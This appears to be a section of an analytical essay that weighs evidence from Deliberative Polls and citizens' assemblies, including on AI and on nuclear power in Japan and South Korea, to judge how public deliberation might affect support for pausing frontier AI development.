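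Another objection is that people who accept the invitation differ from those who refuse. The Norwegian organisers drew a random sample of 24,001 people and recruited 207, fewer than 1 in 100. Participants were similar to non-participants in sex, income and place of birth, but more of them had higher education (61% versus 36%) and had voted in the last national election (81% versus 69%). Few were over 70.

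Fishkin replies that organisers can measure such differences and that people refuse ordinary polls too. The Norwegian team weighted its results by age, sex and county and got essentially the same answers, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as how open people are to persuasion. Organisers can also reduce refusals. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, a page from the Norwegian research project behind the experiment, reports that people are more willing to come if they are paid more and if they do not have to reveal their opinions publicly.

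In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), Sunstein argued that people who already lean the same way often develop more extreme views after talking to one another. He accepted that Deliberative Polls do not show this pattern consistently, probably because their groups are mixed and their briefings balanced. In the American polls that Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans instead shrank by a small but real amount, 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

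Randomly assigning participants to groups would not balance each group's views on a pause. If 67% of participants arrived in favour, about eight in ten groups of ten people would start with a majority for a pause, and only about one in fourteen with a majority who did not favour it. Support could then rise partly because supporters kept hearing other supporters. Organisers could reduce this risk by putting equal numbers from each side in every group, but the groups would no longer resemble the public.

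Critics also doubt that the effects of deliberation last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin et al., 2024) followed up America in One Room, a 2019 Deliberative Poll. About a year after the event, participants voted differently from the control group, which the researchers attributed to greater political engagement. This is better evidence that deliberation has a lasting effect on people's interest in politics than on their opinions about each policy.

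Fishkin's more basic reply is that the poll is meant to show what people think under good conditions, so the result still has value if they later return to their earlier views. This may reassure legislators less, because the considered opinion of a few hundred people does not tell them how millions who never attended will vote. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a 2004 proposal by Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman for a "Deliberation Day", on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. It also examines whether an AI-assisted moderator could make deliberation on that scale more practical.

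### What people think of AI after deliberating

The most informative experiment on AI took place in Norway in June and September 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, 2024) asked people about three decisions that officials might make with AI's help: where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole. Answers ran from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral. The averages in the supplementary material cover 118 people who deliberated and 89 in the control group.

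| Use of AI | Deliberators, before and after | Control group, before and after | Change due to deliberating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 to 5.22 | 4.19 to 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 to 5.17 | 4.00 to 4.06 | +0.80 |
| Parole | 3.58 to 4.49 | 3.49 to 3.42 | +0.97 |

The deliberators became more favourable to all three uses by nearly a point, while the control group's views hardly changed. Average opinion on the parole use went from mild opposition to mild support. Participants also said they knew more about AI than before. At least for these uses, some of the initial wariness seems to have come from unfamiliarity.

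The questions were easy to agree with, because they were about whether the authorities should be *open* to using AI. They also concerned narrow tools that officials would control. After deliberating, someone could be happy for software to suggest a town for a refugee family and still want companies to stop building systems that outperform humans.

A larger Deliberative Poll found a similar change in attitudes. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the poll, which was about chatbots and had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They met by video in 166 small groups, with AI moderating the discussion, and each country had its own control group. According to CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's lab, participants saw AI's impact more positively afterwards, and the shift was especially notable among people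 who had not been familiar with AI.

Meta, which makes chatbots, was a partner in the forum. The agenda included whether chatbots should be human-like and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships. Participants therefore discussed how to design chatbots rather than whether anyone should develop their successors.

Deliberation does not simply turn people into AI enthusiasts. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *People Shaping AI* describes a later forum on AI agents, involving several companies, where participants were cautious about high-stakes uses but more open to them with safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Public participation is essential to decide the future of AI* covers an earlier American assembly, where randomly selected adults from 21 states heard eight experts and recognised tradeoffs between AI's benefits and risks, including in medicine. Most voters in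 the AI Policy Institute's poll likewise preferred guardrails to a ban.

In October 2025, Stanford's most recent national Deliberative Poll on AI policy in the United States brought together 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado to discuss that state's Consumer AI Act. The control groups had 273 and 67 members, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The act regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as hiring, health care and housing. Participants discussed consumers' rights and companies' legal duties, but not generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and today's frontier models. Their opinions on questions such as who should answer for a flawed tenant-screening program are weak evidence of whether they would support halting work on superintelligence.

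### An evening at Harvard

A public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 dealt with extinction. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. One of Kestin's counterarguments was that models trained on human writing might be better able to understand human goals.

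Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the survey answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event. The attendees' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%.

That jump in the median overstates the change. People chose from seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and each median is the midpoint of a band, so it can rise by 20 points when only a few people near the middle move up a band. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of attendees did not change their answer.

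Attendees who had known little about the subject changed their estimates most. Sixty percent of them gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The newcomers may have learned something the experts already knew, or they may have been less able to spot weak points in what they heard.

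The audience was far from typical. About 180 people chose to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and the comparison includes only half of them. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. The two questions were worded differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Soares was also the only invited advocate, and he is one of the study's two authors. Kestin, the moderator, raised some objections, but that is a weak substitute for hearing from an expert who believes them. The study had no control group, and people who have just applauded a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, including the self-selected audience and the social pressure.

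The survey told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded" and did not ask about a pause, so the estimates describe a world without one. An attendee whose estimate rose from 50% to 70% saw more danger in continuing but had not said how much of that danger a pause would remove.

People new to AI became more positive about it in Meta's forum, while people new to the extinction argument became more afraid at Harvard. Both changes could be well founded, since they concern different questions. But if newcomers were just following the arguments they had recently heard, as Zaller's theory predicts, a Deliberative Poll on a pause would need evenly matched experts even more than most such polls do.

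### Japan after Fukushima

Nuclear power offers a better test of whether people still want to give up a dreaded technology after studying the question. The Japanese government held a Deliberative Poll on nuclear power in August 2012, about 17 months after the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. Over a weekend in Tokyo, 285 people considered whether it should supply none, 15%, or 20–25% of Japan's electricity in 2030.

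In the first telephone survey, 33% of participants favoured no nuclear power. This rose to 41% when they arrived in Tokyo, after they had received the briefing, and to 47% by the end of the weekend. Support for the option with the largest nuclear share stayed at about 13%.

Participants' support for the zero option rose, but about 60% of the rise came before the discussions began, so the briefing or the fierce public debate that summer seems to have mattered more than the meetings. The figures compare opinion before and after without subtracting the change in a control group, so we can't tell how far opinion would have moved anyway.

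In September 2012 the government adopted the goal of ending nuclear power during the 2030s. It lost the December election, and the new government dropped the goal.

### Two half-built reactors in South Korea

In 2017, South Korea's government paused most of the construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, for about three months and let a panel of citizens recommend what to do. The reactors were already nearly 30% complete, but President Moon Jae-in had promised during his campaign to scrap them. The panel studied written materials and online lectures for about a month and then met for three days in October, and 471 people stayed to the end.

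| Survey | Resume construction | Cancel the reactors | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Last | 59.5% | 40.5% | Not an option |

Support for finishing the reactors rose by 23 percentage points, and the government resumed construction. Support for cancelling them also rose, by 13 points, so the table doesn't show that the public gave up its fears once it learned the facts.

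Among people who had taken a side in the first survey, 57% wanted construction to resume (36.6% out of 64.2%). In the last survey the figure was 59.5%. The balance barely changed because the undecided split in much the same way as everyone else. Some people must have switched sides, though these totals don't show it, but the main effect of the process was that a third of the panel formed an opinion.

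About 53% of the panel favoured reducing the country's reliance on nuclear power in the longer run, while 36% favoured keeping it at the same level and 10% wanted to increase it. Many members evidently wanted to finish these two reactors and build fewer in future.

### Why the two countries differed

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the panels answered different questions. The Japanese panel chose a target for 18 years away, while the Korean panel decided whether construction at one site should go ahead. When the Koreans considered the long term, a majority also leaned away from nuclear power, though they favored reducing it, which is a weaker demand than ending it, as the Japanese preferred.

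The drawbacks of cancelling were also easier to see in South Korea. Cancelling the reactors meant writing off completed work, compensating contractors and ending jobs. Finishing a project that is nearly a third complete also costs less than building a new one, though the money already spent is not in itself a reason to continue. In Japan, almost all the reactors were already idle that summer, and the country had avoided widespread blackouts. Japan was spending more on imported fuel, but a participant could conclude from daily life in Tokyo that the country could manage without nuclear power.

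Unlike South Korea, Japan had also just had a catastrophe, which damaged trust in the companies and officials who had called the plants safe. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed.

Neither outcome fits the zero-risk reading perfectly. If dread made people ignore costs, the Korean panel should have been harder to persuade to finish the reactors. The Japanese panel should have moved away from zero if the wish for it were only a first reaction. A supporter of Sunstein's account could reply that the Japanese participants made one another more afraid over the weekend, but some people in the room defended the 15% and 20–25% options, and most of the change came before the weekend.

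A pause on AI resembles the Korean decision in some ways. It would interrupt work that already involves money and jobs, and somebody would have to decide when to restart. A permanent ban on superintelligence is closer to the Japanese zero option, since it concerns future technology that people have not yet paid for. Deliberation might therefore weaken support for an immediate halt while leaving people keen on strict long-term limits, though the precedents support this only as a reasonable guess.

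Both cases concerned nuclear power, which differs from AI in ways that could change the result. AI has no failure record comparable to the decades of reactor data that engineers had by 2012. Panels could also compare nuclear power with gas, coal or solar at roughly known prices, but nobody can estimate the value of a cure that a larger model might or might not find. Finally, a panel of Americans considering a pause would have to judge what China would do, which no briefing could settle, whereas South Korea can cancel a reactor without giving China a lead.

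### Putting a pause to the public

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development. They argue that AI companies and governments are in a "stag hunt", a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but will defect if they doubt the others. In their view, each would prefer a shared slowdown to a temporary lead in a dangerous race, but they need a way to verify one another's conduct and a witness they all believe. The proposed assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both the companies and national governments.

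Such an assembly might not want to set a slower pace, although the title implies that it would. Moon's government had to build two reactors that the president had promised to scrap, and supporters of a pause would also have to accept the risk that an assembly decides against them.

In August 2026, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a faster process, in which AI companies would use their own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months. Online deliberations would follow, then national assemblies and a global one. Landemore admits that the models are not neutral and tend to compress the world's moral diversity. The lack of neutrality is a bigger problem when the subject is a pause, because the companies running the consultation are the ones that might have to stop.

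Hewitt and colleagues tested whether conversations with chatbots change opinions in the way deliberation does. They had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six AI models about one of 12 topics or, for comparison, about travel. Across 65 proposals, the average shifts in opinion tended to match those in earlier Deliberative Polls, but not after the conversations about travel. The spread of opinion grew slightly after the chatbot conversations, whereas it had narrowed after deliberation. The topics included taxes, voting, energy and chatbot design, but not a halt to AI development.

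*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that assemblies decide questions of values and acceptable risk and leave technical diagnosis to specialists. It also suggests convening an assembly before an emergency, so that officials who must act quickly already know the public's limits. A pause raises both kinds of question. Citizens are well placed to say whether a 1% risk is tolerable and who should decide when to end the pause, but not to judge whether a particular model can escape its sandbox.

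Organisers would have to put a pause on the agenda themselves. Another forum post, *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, says AI safety probably would not come up by default in most countries. Consistent with this, forty randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*.

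The number of participants also limits what a deliberative event can detect. A Deliberative Poll with as many national participants and controls as Stanford's in 2025 would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 12 percentage points in support for a pause, if people's answers before and after had a correlation of 0.5. It would be large enough to detect a shift the size of South Korea's, but it could easily miss a fall from 67% to 60%. With a result that small, both supporters and opponents of a pause could say that deliberation had proved them right.
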